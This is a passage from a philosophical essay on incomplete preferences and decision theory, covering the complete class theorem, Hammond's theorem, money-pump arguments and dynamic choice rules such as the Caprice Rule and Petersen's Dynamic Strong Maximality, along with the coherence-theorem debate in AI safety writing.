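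Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because agents seldom know which offers will come. In the rain example, suppose an agent that swaps to B has some probability of being offered A+, which it would accept. Swapping is better than keeping A across the whole range only if that probability is above 0.8. Below that, an agent that looks ahead may still refuse to swap, and it will sometimes miss A+. But refusing is reasonable, because the swap could leave it with B when A was the better bet.

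The committee in the table is a harder case for Thornley, because it receives only one offer each time. No further offer follows the swap from A to B, so an agent that starts planning when it already holds a bet sees nothing wrong with its vetoes. To reject the policy of always using them, it has to compare policies before it knows which bet it will start with. The better policy never requires it to accept a swap to something it disprefers. A single agent could therefore follow that policy without a binding contract, as long as it remembers what it decided and has no rule that makes it keep what it has.

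## Do undominated choices always maximise some expected utility?

An expected utility maximiser could also have adopted the policy that improved on the committee's vetoes. If the probability of rain is exactly 0.475, A is worth 4.75, while B and A+ are both worth 5.25. A maximiser with that probability always swaps A for B and is indifferent between B and A+, so it can accept the second swap a third of the time. But no probability makes both vetoes maximise expected utility, because keeping A instead of B does so only if the probability of rain is at least 0.5, and keeping B instead of A+ only if it is at most 0.475.

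So in this example the dominated policy is also the one that no maximiser would follow. The critic in the LessWrong exchange thinks this is no coincidence, and relies on the complete class theorem and a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988.

### The complete class theorem

*Complete Class* (Abram Demski, 2018) presents the theorem for an agent that doesn't know which of finitely many states the world is in. The agent may make an observation before it takes one of finitely many actions. A decision rule specifies what it will do after each observation. The theorem needs four assumptions.

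1. Every action has a numerical loss in every state, and a lower loss is better.
2. The agent knows how likely each observation is in each state.
3. The agent can randomise between rules, and values the result in each state by its expected loss.
4. The agent rejects a rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Demski calls a rule with no such rival admissible.

None of these assumptions is about how likely the states are, but together they imply that every admissible rule has the lowest possible expected loss on some probability distribution over the states. Conversely, a rule with the lowest possible expected loss is admissible if the distribution gives every state a positive probability, because any rule that was better in some state and worse in none would have a lower expected loss.

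Without that condition, an agent could maximise expected utility and still choose a dominated option. An agent certain of rain is indifferent between bet A and a bet that pays 10 if it rains and 5 if it is dry, so it might take A, which is dominated. If there are infinitely many actions, some undominated ones maximise expected utility only for an agent that gives some state zero probability. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain and pays a penalty equal to the square of the error. Announcing 0 is the only way to avoid a penalty if it stays dry, so no other announcement dominates it, but only someone certain of dry weather would choose it. Demski corrected his post after a commenter raised a case like this.

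Demski prefers the argument from the complete class theorem to arguments in which a trader exploits an agent. Those arguments rely on bets and trades that the agent may never be offered. The theorem compares the agent's rule with other rules for the decision it actually faces, so one can use the theorem to help the agent rather than exploit it.

### How a coin removes the sure payment

The proof uses a graph with the payoff if it rains on one axis and the payoff if it is dry on the other. A is the point (10, 0), B is (0, 10) and the sure payment C is (4.5, 4.5). The agent can reach any point on the straight line between A and B by tossing a suitably biased coin to choose between them. M, the fair coin, is the midpoint (5, 5). C lies below the line, and choosing A with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, and B otherwise, pays more than 4.5 on average whether it rains or stays dry.

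Now take an option that no mixture beats. The points that are better in both kinds of weather lie above it and to the right, and the agent can't reach any of them. The points it can reach form a region without dents, because the agent can mix any two of them. A straight line can always separate two such regions if they don't overlap. Here it passes through the option, and its equation is

w · (payoff if it rains) + (1 − w) · (payoff if it is dry) = constant,

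where w is between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the expected utility if the probability of rain is w. No point that the agent can reach lies above the line, so the option has the highest expected utility at that probability. For M, w must be 0.5. For A, it can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

If the agent can't toss a coin to choose between A and B, C can be undominated even though no probability makes it the best choice. In Demski's more extreme example, one action yields 2 in each of two states, a second yields 1 and 10, and a third yields 10 and 1. The first action has the highest minimum, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two has an expected value of 5.5 in each state.

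The theorem guarantees only that an undominated option maximises expected utility on some probability, which may lie outside the range the agent considers plausible. Suppose the agent can choose either A, which pays 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, or a sure 6.2. The sure payment doesn't dominate A, and A is best if the probability of rain is above 0.62. But an agent whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 prefers the sure payment on every probability in that range.

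To find a probability within the range, we redraw the graph with expected utility at probability 0.4 on one axis and at 0.6 on the other. A is now (4, 6), B is (6, 4), C is (4.5, 4.5) and M is (5, 5). The line through an undominated option now gives weights for 0.4 and 0.6, and averaging them with those weights gives a probability between the two. A is best from 0.5 to 0.6, B is best from 0.4 to 0.5, and M ties with both at 0.5.

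This is why DiGiovanni had to assume that the set has no holes. If it contained only 0.4 and 0.6, no mixture would beat M at both, but M would be best at neither. If the set has no holes and the agent can mix its options freely, maximality and E-admissibility (being best at some probability in the set) permit the same options. The argument about whether an agent may take C therefore matters only for agents that can't randomise, or that don't value a coin toss at the average of its results.

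### Where the theorem assumes completeness

The first assumption of the complete class theorem is that each action has a number in each state, so the agent can rank any two actions within a state. Thornley objects that the theorem therefore does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences, and can't show that they choose dominated strategies.

This is right about the person who can't rank the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because no uncertainty about the world explains that gap. But it does not help the agent in the rain example, who knows what every bet pays in each kind of weather and always wants more. That agent can't rank options that do better in different weather, and the theorem doesn't assume that it can. If it chooses an undominated option from a menu that includes all the mixtures, its choice maximises expected utility under some probabilities for the weather, even though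 its preferences are incomplete.

The result extends to gaps in values. Demski points out that the proof doesn't require the states to be states of the world. If they are people with different preferences, the theorem resembles John Harsanyi's argument that rational collective decisions maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The utility functions that represent a single agent's gaps can take the place of those people.

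In Thornley's ice cream example, the two utility functions assign pistachio (10, 7) and mint with chocolate chips (8, 11). If the first function has weight w, pistachio is worth 7 + 3w and mint with chips is worth 11 − 3w, so pistachio is best when w is at least 2/3 and mint with chips is best when w is at most 2/3. Either choice therefore maximises expected utility under some weighting. But this result relies on the set of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues derived from the other axioms, and the person still has no preference between the two flavours.

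Demski also derives utilities instead of assuming losses, by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a ranking of actions in each state. He then outlines, but does not fully prove, a way to avoid assuming probabilities for the coin tosses. In this outline, how the coins land is part of the state of the world, and the independence axiom then follows from admissibility, although some utilities may be infinite. In all these versions, the agent still needs a complete ranking within each state.

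### Hammond's theorem

Hammond tried to derive the ranking instead of assuming it. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates his result for decision trees with known chances. The agent chooses at some points of a tree, chance decides at others, and each branch ends in a consequence. A rule specifies which options are acceptable at each point where the agent chooses. His premises are as follows.

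1. The rule always marks at least one option as acceptable.
2. It covers every finite tree that one could build from the consequences.
3. What it marks at any point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead (consistency).
4. If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule permits the same ones in both (consequentialism).
5. If an option is acceptable at a series of odds that approach a limit, it is also acceptable at the limit (continuity).

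The first four premises imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and adding the fifth implies that the agent maximises expected utility. Without the fifth, the agent could rank options by the chance of one consequence and use the chance of another only to break ties, and no utility function can represent that ranking.

Hammond's 1988 version also covers states without known probabilities. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a summary of it that the AI model Claude wrote and Hammond endorsed. To obtain probabilities for the states, the 1988 version needs some conditions on the menu of consequences and the further premise that the state doesn't affect the choice if it doesn't affect what the agent receives.

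Completeness comes from the first premise and from how Hammond infers preferences from the rule. In a tree with one choice, between A and B, the rule must mark A, B or both. Hammond infers that A is better if the rule marks only A, and that they are equally good if it marks both, so no possible result counts as a gap. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) explicitly defines indifference as choosing both members of a pair, and notes that completeness follows immediately. An agent could avoid completeness by marking nothing, as in Gerasimou's model of deferral, but Hammond would add abstaining to the menu whenever it was possible.

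In a comment on Grilo's post, DiGiovanni asked whether the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete. Grilo agreed and posted another answer from Claude, who said that we cannot use the theorem to tell whether an agent finds two options equally good or finds them incomparable and picks between them arbitrarily.

This is correct for a single pair, but it understates the theorem, because the ranking must also be transitive. Suppose maximality leaves a gap between A and B, and another between B and A+, a slightly improved version of A. If we record these gaps as ties, A is as good as B and B is as good as A+, so transitivity implies that A is as good as A+. But A+ is better than A. Maximality must therefore violate one of Hammond's premises, and we can identify which one using two decision trees.

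- In one tree, the agent chooses between A, A+ and B all at once. Maximality permits A+ and B.
- In the other, the agent either takes A+ or goes on to a choice between A and B.

The trees offer the same bets, so by consequentialism B must be acceptable in the second tree too. The agent can reach B only by going on, so going on must be acceptable. By consistency, the agent must then treat the choice between A and B as it would treat that choice on its own, so it may take A. But A was not acceptable in the first tree, so the agent violates consequentialism. It could avoid this by refusing A once it has turned down A+, but it would then violate consistency.

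An agent may satisfy all of Hammond's premises and still feel unable to compare A with B. But if it permits both, it has to choose the sweetened option A+ over B, so its gap would look like indifference under the sweetening test.

Hammond regards consistency as almost a tautology, because an agent that has reached a later point faces only what lies ahead, and an earlier recommendation no longer binds it. If an earlier resolution matters, he would count keeping or breaking it as part of the consequence. He allows anything relevant to the choice to be counted this way, and admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if one extends the consequences far enough.

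An agent with gaps could accept that invitation and distinguish A from "A after turning down A+". It would then satisfy consequentialism, but Hammond's second premise would require its rule to cover strange trees in which the agent gets "A after turning down A+" although nobody ever offered it A+. It seems simpler to reject consistency and hold that past choices can affect which options are acceptable now. Hammond gives a reason to think they can't, but a defender of gaps doesn't have to accept it.

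### From one choice to a whole ranking

DiGiovanni was right that maximin, the worst-case rule, picks something that some expected utility maximiser would also pick, provided that there is only one choice to make, all mixtures of the options are available, and the range of probabilities has no gaps. If another mixture were better at every probability in the range, its worst case would be better too, and maximin would have picked it.

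The critic's counterexample concerns the agent's whole ranking. It starts from a worst-case agent that likes a coin toss between two options better than either option, and then sweetens both options a little. In the rain example, M is worth 5 at every probability. A+ and B+ may each be worth as little as 4.5, so the worst-case agent prefers M to A+ and also prefers M to B+. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, because

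EU(A+) + EU(B+) = (10p + 0.5) + (10.5 − 10p) = 11,

where p is the probability of rain. At least one of the two is therefore worth 5.5 or more, whatever p is.

The table shows what the worst-case agent chooses from several menus when all mixtures are allowed, and the probabilities in its range at which that choice is best. M+ is a fair coin toss between A+ and B+.

| Menu | Choice | Best if the probability of rain is |
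|---|---|---|
| A, B | M | 0.5 |
| M, A+ | M | 0.4 to 0.45 |
| M, B+ | M | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| M, A+, B+ | M+ | 0.5 |

Each choice alone is consistent with maximising some expected utility, but no single maximiser would make all of them. Minimax regret has the same problem. From M and A+, it selects a mixture with a three-quarters chance of A+, which is best only at 0.45. From M and B+, it selects a mixture with a three-quarters chance of B+, which is best only at 0.55.

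This need not be a problem for someone who makes only one choice. But suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent will choose between M and A+ or between M and B+. If it applies the worst-case rule after the coin has landed, it takes M either way and gets 5 on average. If it had planned before the toss to take A+ in the first case and B+ in the second, it would have had M+, which is worth 5.5 whatever the weather. The critic used a game like this to turn a claim about preferences into one about behaviour.

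The worst-case agent could avoid the loss by applying its rule to whole plans before the coin lands. It would then choose the plan worth 5.5, but carrying out that plan would require taking A+ at a point where applying the rule afresh would lead it to choose M. DiGiovanni was not convinced that the reduction fails for sequences of choices. He has a point if the agent uses its rule to evaluate whole plans, but the critic is right if the agent applies the rule anew at each step.

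Similar reasoning applies to maximality. An agent with a gap might take A from a menu of A and B, and B from a menu of A+ and B. If a fair coin decides which menu it gets, this policy is worth 5 whatever the weather. Taking B from the first menu and A+ from the second is worth 5.25. If the chances of the menus are unequal but known, the agent can still gain by sometimes switching its choice on each menu, at rates that give it B as often as before and replace some of the A's with A+.

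So an agent that compares whole policies and rejects dominated ones would not show this pattern when it knows the odds of the menus. This supports the critic more than the worst-case example does, because the pattern is how one would hope to observe a gap. The agent can still have a gap between policies, since it may have no preference between two undominated ones. But once it adopts a policy, its choices from the various menus all fit one probability.

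The result depends on the agent knowing that the menus are unrelated to the weather. If the agent doesn't know this, perhaps because whoever offers the bets may have seen a forecast, we must treat each combination of menu and weather as a separate state. When the second menu comes up, B does worse than A+ if it rains and better if it is dry, and the agent's choice from the first menu doesn't affect either outcome. The policy of taking A from the first menu and B from the second is then undominated.

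By the complete class theorem, this policy must still maximise expected utility under some distribution. It does so under one where rain is likely if the menu is A and B but unlikely if it is A+ and B, though the agent need not believe this. One could construct a similar distribution for any pair of menus, so if the theorem allows such distributions, it does not restrict how choices from one menu relate to choices from another.

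This also affects Demski's proposal for doing without the second assumption, that the agent knows how likely each observation is in each state. He suggests treating the observation as part of the state. For example, a day on which the thermometer is wrong would be a different state from a day on which it is right. As he says, one can still describe every problem this way. But one policy can then dominate another only if it is no worse in any of these finer states. Fewer policies are therefore dominated, so the requirement to avoid dominated policies is easier to satisfy.

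### Which probability, and whether to use one

DiGiovanni has two replies that apply even where the theorems hold. One is that the theorems don't identify the probability an agent should use. In the table, the probability that fits the worst-case agent changes with the menu of options.

Avoiding dominated options also doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs. Suppose bet A pays 10 if it rains. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of rain, with no evidence for that confidence, will take A over a sure 9.8. This choice is undominated because A pays more if it rains. But if the evidence supports a probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6, the choice gives up at least 3.8 units of expected utility. An agent that adopts a probability only to avoid dominated choices can do so with an absurd probability as well as a reasonable one.

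DiGiovanni's other reply, from his exchange with Grilo in August 2026, concerns how the agent deliberates. He quoted a 2024 essay. *Winning isn't enough* argues that an agent is disposed to play dominated strategies if nobody can model its behaviour as that of a Bayesian with some prior and utility function. It doesn't follow that the agent has to write down probabilities and utilities and calculate the best policy from them.

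A commenter on Demski's post had made the same criticism with an example from bargaining theory. In John Nash's solution, two people choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. This outcome always maximises some weighted sum of their utilities too, but other outcomes may maximise the same sum. The commenter called the weighted sum "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure" and thought the point counted against Bayesianism as well.

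The rain example has this feature. At a probability of 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them are worth 5, so a maximiser with that probability can take M but has no more reason to take M than A. The worst-case rule selects only M, so it explains why the agent tossed a coin better than the probability of 0.5 does. Demski said that he basically agreed with the criticism and would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory it leads to.

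The critic in the LessWrong exchange replied that the theorems are still a reason to favour expected utility. The critic argued that if versions of maximality with more than one probability lead to the same behaviour as maximising expected utility, they describe it more clumsily, and if they don't, some of them lead to dominated choices. DiGiovanni can accept much of this, since avoiding dominated policies is one of the principles he would use to narrow down the permissible options.

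The critic thought this missed the main point, which was that there is an argument for expected utility and none for its rivals. Suppose someone decides by praying to the sun and taking whichever action seems auspicious. Pointing out that a few versions of this method happen to agree with expected utility would be a poor defence of it. DiGiovanni answered that a theorem gives him a reason to change only if his approach loses something by his own standards, or if the theorem shows which particular alternative he should adopt. He also thinks there are positive arguments for imprecise beliefs.

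The comparison with sun worship is unfair to sets of probabilities, because an agent adopts a wide set in response to thin evidence. It is fairer to maximality, because an agent can have a wide set without adopting that rule. Even there, the critic overstates the contrast, since the theorems of Dubra and colleagues and of Nau formally support the preferences that maximality uses. The critic can still say that these theorems provide no way to choose between two options the agent doesn't rank, which is where an argument for a rival to expected utility would be most useful.

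### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. They infer that very capable AI systems will be expected utility maximisers. Thornley argues that no theorem they cite supports the claim about dominated strategies.

Thornley considers the theorems one at a time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Leonard Savage's, and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's all show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximiser, but they don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. Cox's theorem also concerns only belief. The complete class theorem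 is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences within each state. Thornley thinks the remaining arguments, money pumps, need disputable assumptions about how agents choose and so aren't theorems.

One respondent objected that theorems have assumptions too, and offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. It concerns an agent that has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and that no series of switches can return to its starting world with less money. If this agent would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, it would not pay to move from C back to A. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility.

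The respondent had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness by assigning a price to every switch. The agent in the rain example has no price for switching from A to B.

The same respondent made a better objection, that nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in ordinary English. The claim about dominated strategies does follow from the complete class theorem if we add that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, as Thornley agreed. The two then disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or used shorthand. The shorthand would be harmless in most contexts, but not in an argument against preferential gaps, because it leaves out the assumption of completeness, which defenders of gaps reject.

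Hammond's theorem is a stronger challenge to Thornley than the theorems on his list, because it doesn't assume a complete ranking. His claim is still literally true of it, since its premises concern consistency between decision trees, not dominated strategies. But anyone who finds those premises compelling has an argument against any gap that survives sweetening. They can't dismiss the theorem just because its first premise records gaps as ties.

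Thornley's agent avoids dominated strategies by never taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Other respondents questioned whether an agent that does this still has preferential gaps. One argued that the agent may have incomplete preferences internally, but its choices look increasingly like those of an agent with complete preferences as it accumulates commitments. Another asked how resolving always to take B over a worse version of A differs from coming to prefer B.

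Thornley answered that whether the policy creates a preference depends on what we mean by "preference". If preferring B to the worse version of A just means reliably choosing B, adopting the policy creates that preference. If it also means taking opportunities to make B more likely and the worse version of A less likely, the agent might follow the policy without having the preference. The respondent suspected that an agent that didn't take such opportunities would be vulnerable to offers that change the odds between the two. Thornley added that timing matters even on the simpler definition. An agent that fills a preferential gap only when a series of choices requires it may keep many other gaps for a long time, which is enough to matter for his proposal about shutdown.

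## Gaps in a sequence of choices: money pumps and rules that use the past

Thornley's agent refuses any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this policy, two trades could leave it worse off. Suppose it holds A+, the bet on rain with half a unit added, and a trader offers B, the bet on dry weather, in exchange. The agent has a preferential gap between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A, the plain bet on rain, for B. The agent has a gap there too, so it may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with its original bet minus the half unit, and is worse off whether it rains or stays dry.

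Each swap was permissible on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the name "dynamic choice problem" for such cases, where a series of choices turns out badly for the agent although each one seemed fine.

### Losses that preferences force and losses they allow

The agent's preferences do not require either swap. The best-known money pumps instead exploit circular preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer, having followed a preference at every step.

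An agent who foresees all three offers can avoid exploitation by stopping after the first change. Gustafsson therefore describes another version, in which the exploiter asks for payment at the start. The agent pays because, if it refused, its own later choices would lead to something it likes even less. He calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if going along is always rationally permissible but not always required.

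The pump with A+, B and A is non-forcing, so the trader isn't guaranteed a profit. The agent may keep B after the first swap, and then the trader has only exchanged one bet for another.

Maximality also allows, but does not require, an agent to refuse both of Elga's (2010) coin bets, which together guarantee a gain of 5. If the probability of heads is p, the bet that wins on tails is worth 15 − 25p and the other is worth 25p − 10. These values add up to 5, so at least one bet is worth 2.5 or more, and no expected utility maximiser refuses both. An agent that refuses both loses nothing it already had, but it ends up 5 worse off than if it had accepted both.

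It is fair to answer the worry about traders by saying that a loss the agent is free to avoid is no argument against its preferences. But a rule that lets the agent go from A+ to B to A permits a course of action that the agent itself ranks below doing nothing, so the rule needs an addition. Gustafsson thinks no acceptable addition will save preferential gaps, and he tries to show this by turning the permitted loss into a forced one.

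### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

In plain words, his premises are as follows.

1. A gap between two options survives some worsening of one of them. (Gustafsson treats this as part of what he means by a gap.)
2. If it survives some worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.
3. It is irrational to give up something and then knowingly take a worse version of it, or to pay for what one could have kept for free.
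4. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
6. It does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.
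7. The agent predicts its later choices and takes the predictions into account, at least at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
8. The series of offers in the argument is possible.
9. If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Suppose the agent holding A+ makes both swaps. By premise 3 the sequence is irrational, so by premise 4 one of the swaps is irrational. By premise 5 it can't be the second, because A+ is gone by then and the agent has no preference between B and A, so the first swap is irrational. By premise 6, the first swap is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep B. The agent must therefore keep A+.

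This protects the agent from the simple pump but exposes it to a longer one. Suppose the agent holds A++, the bet on rain with a full unit added. It knows it will receive up to four offers in the order below, and that accepting any of them ends the trading.

| Step | Offer | If the agent refuses | What it does, on Gustafsson's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | it may end up with A | accepts |
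| 2 | A | it will end up with B+ | either |
| 3 | B+ | it may end up with B | accepts |
| 4 | B | it keeps A++ | either |

The agent reasons from the last step back to the first. At step 4 it has a gap between B and A++, so it might take either. Refusing B+ at step 3 could therefore leave it with B, which is worse than B+, and could not get it anything it prefers to B+. Precaution therefore requires it to accept B+. Step 2 is then in effect a choice between A and B+, which the agent doesn't rank, so it might take A. Refusing A+ at step 1 could leave it with A, which is worse than A+, and could not get it anything it prefers to A+. It therefore accepts A+, although it could have kept A++ by refusing every offer. It loses half a unit whatever the weather, and this time its preferences and the premises together force the loss.

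It is odd that the agent takes B+ at step 3 to guard against what it would do at step 4, where it could simply keep A++. If it knew that it always keeps what it has when its preferences don't settle the choice, it would have no reason to take this precaution. Gustafsson replies to this objection that the case for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent believes it will do. If the objector means that it would be irrational for the agent to depart from its usual tiebreaker, the objector is rejecting premise 5.

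That seems right, and it shows how much the argument depends on Premise 5. If an agent is certain that it will keep B, gives up A+ to get it, and then takes A after all, its mistake, if it made one, was surely at the second step. Premise 5 prevents us from saying so. The premise is close to Hammond's consistency condition, and someone who rejected that condition to save gaps from his theorem can reject Premise 5 for the same reason.

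Gustafsson describes another money pump with the same structure as the holiday puzzle. Precaution doesn't help in this one, because both ways of placing the $50 lead to a choice in which the traveller may take the bare tickets. He doesn't think it is a plausible way to exploit anyone, but it shows that a defender of gaps needs a rule about the past even if nobody is trying to make money.

### Three rules

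Thornley calls his policy the Caprice Rule. An agent that has swapped A+ for B has turned down A+, which it prefers to A, so it may not then swap B for A and keeps B. If the agent has never turned down anything better than what is on offer, it may choose freely.

The rule helps in Elga's case only if we count as turned down everything the agent could have ended up with, including the pair of bets. Ending up with nothing is worse than the pair, so an agent that has refused the first bet must accept the second. If we counted only the first bet, which is worth anything from −10 to 15, the agent could refuse the second as well, because ending up with nothing is not worse than the first bet. The rule therefore has to compare whole plans, or what they lead to, and not just the items on each menu.

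In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) thinks that transitivity is too much to ask of an agent with incomplete preferences. (He is not the Seamus Bradley who discussed the holiday puzzle.) He gives the example of a teacher who knows only a range for each pupil's marks.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
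| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two pupils as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equal, because each is better in one subject. Ann and Carol are level in both, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Richard Bradley doesn't think ranking them this way would be a mistake, but he denies that the teacher has to do it.

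Instead of transitivity, he requires only that no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. This condition is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who showed that preferences have a completion if and only if they satisfy it.

Under Richard Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first removes every option to which it prefers another on the menu. It then removes any option it finds equal to one already removed, and repeats this second step until no more options drop out. If the teacher has one prize to award, Bob drops out because Ann ranks above him, and Carol drops out because she ranks equal with Bob. Maximality would allow the teacher to give Carol the prize. Richard Bradley proves that his rule leaves at least one option on every finite menu if and only if the preferences are Suzumura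 consistent.

The rule doesn't prevent the money pump on its own. When preferences are transitive, as they are in the rain example, it permits exactly what maximality permits. From a single menu of A+, B and A, the agent may take A+ or B. But once the agent has given up A+, the menu contains only B and A, and the rule permits either.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen adapts Strong Maximality to sequences of choices. He wrote it partly to answer John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan at a given point if it meets two conditions:

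- Strong Maximality permits it among the plans still available.
- At no earlier point was another such plan preferred to it.

After the first swap, keeping B and taking A both meet the first condition, but taking A fails the second because the agent could have kept A+, which is better than A. The agent applies the second condition only to plans that meet the first, so it never has to act against a preference between the options still available.

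### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids the losses and missed gains that its preferences merely allow. Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality are enough to make an agent unexploitable when it knows what each choice gives it, even if it never looks ahead.

This is consistent with Gustafsson, because his longer pump forces only an agent that looks ahead and takes precautions. An agent that considers each offer on its own refuses A+ at step 1 and A at step 2, because it already holds A++. At the remaining steps, its preferences allow it to accept or refuse.

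Opportunism requires the second condition of Petersen's rule. He first considers cases of certainty, where the agent knows the whole tree of choices and chance plays no part. The agent may make a new plan at every point. Petersen proves that a plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and that any plan the agent finds acceptable later was part of one it would have accepted at the start. In the simple pump, the agent ends with A+ or B and never with A.

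Under uncertainty, the tree also includes events that the agent doesn't control. The same result holds if the agent's preferences between plans are stable and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The second condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction.

For those cases Petersen has the agent reason backwards from its last choices, as Gustafsson's agent does. This isn't enough by itself. In the holiday puzzle, a traveller who predicts taking the bare tickets on Tuesday, wherever the money goes, has no preference on Monday between the two boxes and may end up without the $50. Petersen shows that Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism, even with a refined form of backward reasoning that considers each way of resolving a tie, but that Dynamic Strong Maximality does.

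In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) presented a similar negative result for ordinary maximality with backward induction, which can fail even if the agent's preferences contain no cycles. *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, his newer paper, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its summary on PhilPeople, it starts from a conflict between Aumann's doubts about completeness and the common view that rational agents carry out their plans consistently. This conflict can arise even in mundane decisions where nobody's preferences change. The earlier work showed that one particular rule is sufficient, whereas in this paper Petersen looks for the most permissive rule that an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences can follow. A defender of gaps would want such a rule in order to forbid as little as possible.

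The theorems about uncertainty don't fully cover the agent in the rain example, whose gaps come from its beliefs. The theorems assume precise probabilities, so they cover only gaps that come from an agent's values. We can apply the results for certainty by treating each bet as a prize, but only if the agent learns nothing about the weather between choices, because a forecast may change the agent's preferences between the bets.

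Petersen also considers unawareness, where the tree continues past the point where the agent expected it to end. The agent might choose A over B without suspecting that B would have led to an offer of A+. Petersen attributes the missed gain to the agent's ignorance rather than its rule, and he is right that an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

An agent's past choices can take away its freedom to choose either of two options that have a preferential gap between them. Suppose it turns down A+ for B, believing this is its last choice, and then someone unexpectedly offers it A in place of B. It has a gap between A and B, but Petersen's extended rule forbids it to take something worse than what it knew it could have had. Since A is worse than A+, it has to keep B. Petersen and others call this loss of freedom trammelling.

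If the unexpected part of the tree contains no new outcomes, trammelling never happens. If it does contain new ones, Petersen gives a limit on how much trammelling can happen. He assumes that the outcomes fall into classes, and that two outcomes are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. Then the number of outcomes that remain open to arbitrary choice is at least the number of classes.

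Suppose the only outcomes are A, A+, B and B+. The agent first turns down A+ for B, and later turns down B+ for A+. It may no longer take A or B when A+ or B+ is available, but it can still pick freely between A+ and B+. The outcomes fall into two classes, the rain bets and the dry-weather bets, and one option from each remains open. The guarantee is modest, since a class might contain a thousand outcomes and still have only one left open.

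The theorem also requires gaps that no improvement can close, like those Thornley wants between trajectories of different lengths. With an ordinary gap, A and B are unranked, but A with 3 units added is better than both. The bets then no longer divide into separate classes, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### The same menu after different histories

All these rules for sequences can make an agent choose differently from the same menu depending on what happened earlier. An agent that received B in exchange for A+ must refuse to swap it for A, whereas one that received B as a gift may accept. In Elga's case, an agent that has refused the first bet must accept the second, even though the second bet's expected value may be as low as −10, whereas an agent that was offered only the second bet may refuse it.

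Gustafsson regards the lost A+ as a sunk cost. He considers whether the agent should assume that its earlier choice was rational, in which case it can't now take A. He finds this implausible because nobody has explained why the rationality of an earlier choice should matter to the agent now. He adds that an agent that ends up with A should regret the first swap, where it gave up something better, but not the second, where it gave up nothing it preferred.

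People who honour sunk costs usually accept a worse future for the sake of the past, as when they sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. The agent that keeps B doesn't do that, because it has no preference for A. The rule therefore doesn't make the agent worse off by its present preferences, so the comparison with sunk costs is much less damaging. A defender still has to give a positive reason for keeping B, since showing that the rule does no harm doesn't provide one.

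An agent that saw both offers coming has such a reason. Before it gave anything up, it compared the possible plans, and the plan that ends with A was worse than the plan of keeping A+. It uses its history only to work out which plans it can still complete. Petersen's theorem for certainty is that the agent's later verdicts agree with its original ones. The dependence on history follows from a single standard, that the agent shouldn't follow a plan worse than another that was available, so it isn't an ad hoc exception for escaping the pump.

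The Caprice Rule is harder to defend for an agent that did not foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A+ for B long ago, sold B at a good price, and must now choose between A and a sure payment of 4.75, neither of which it ranks above the other. Read literally, the rule requires it to take the payment, because A is worse than the A+ it once refused. But A together with the money from selling B may be better than A+. The literal rule is ad hoc here, because it excludes A on the basis of an old refusal even if the agent has lost nothing. The rule should therefore compare total outcomes, as it had to in Elga's case.

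One could also respond to the money pump by saying that the agent prefers B to "A when I could have kept A+". Gustafsson replies that we may distinguish two outcomes in this way only if a rational agent may care about the difference. The defence based on plans doesn't need this distinction, because the agent can value A exactly as it did before.

### What one run can show

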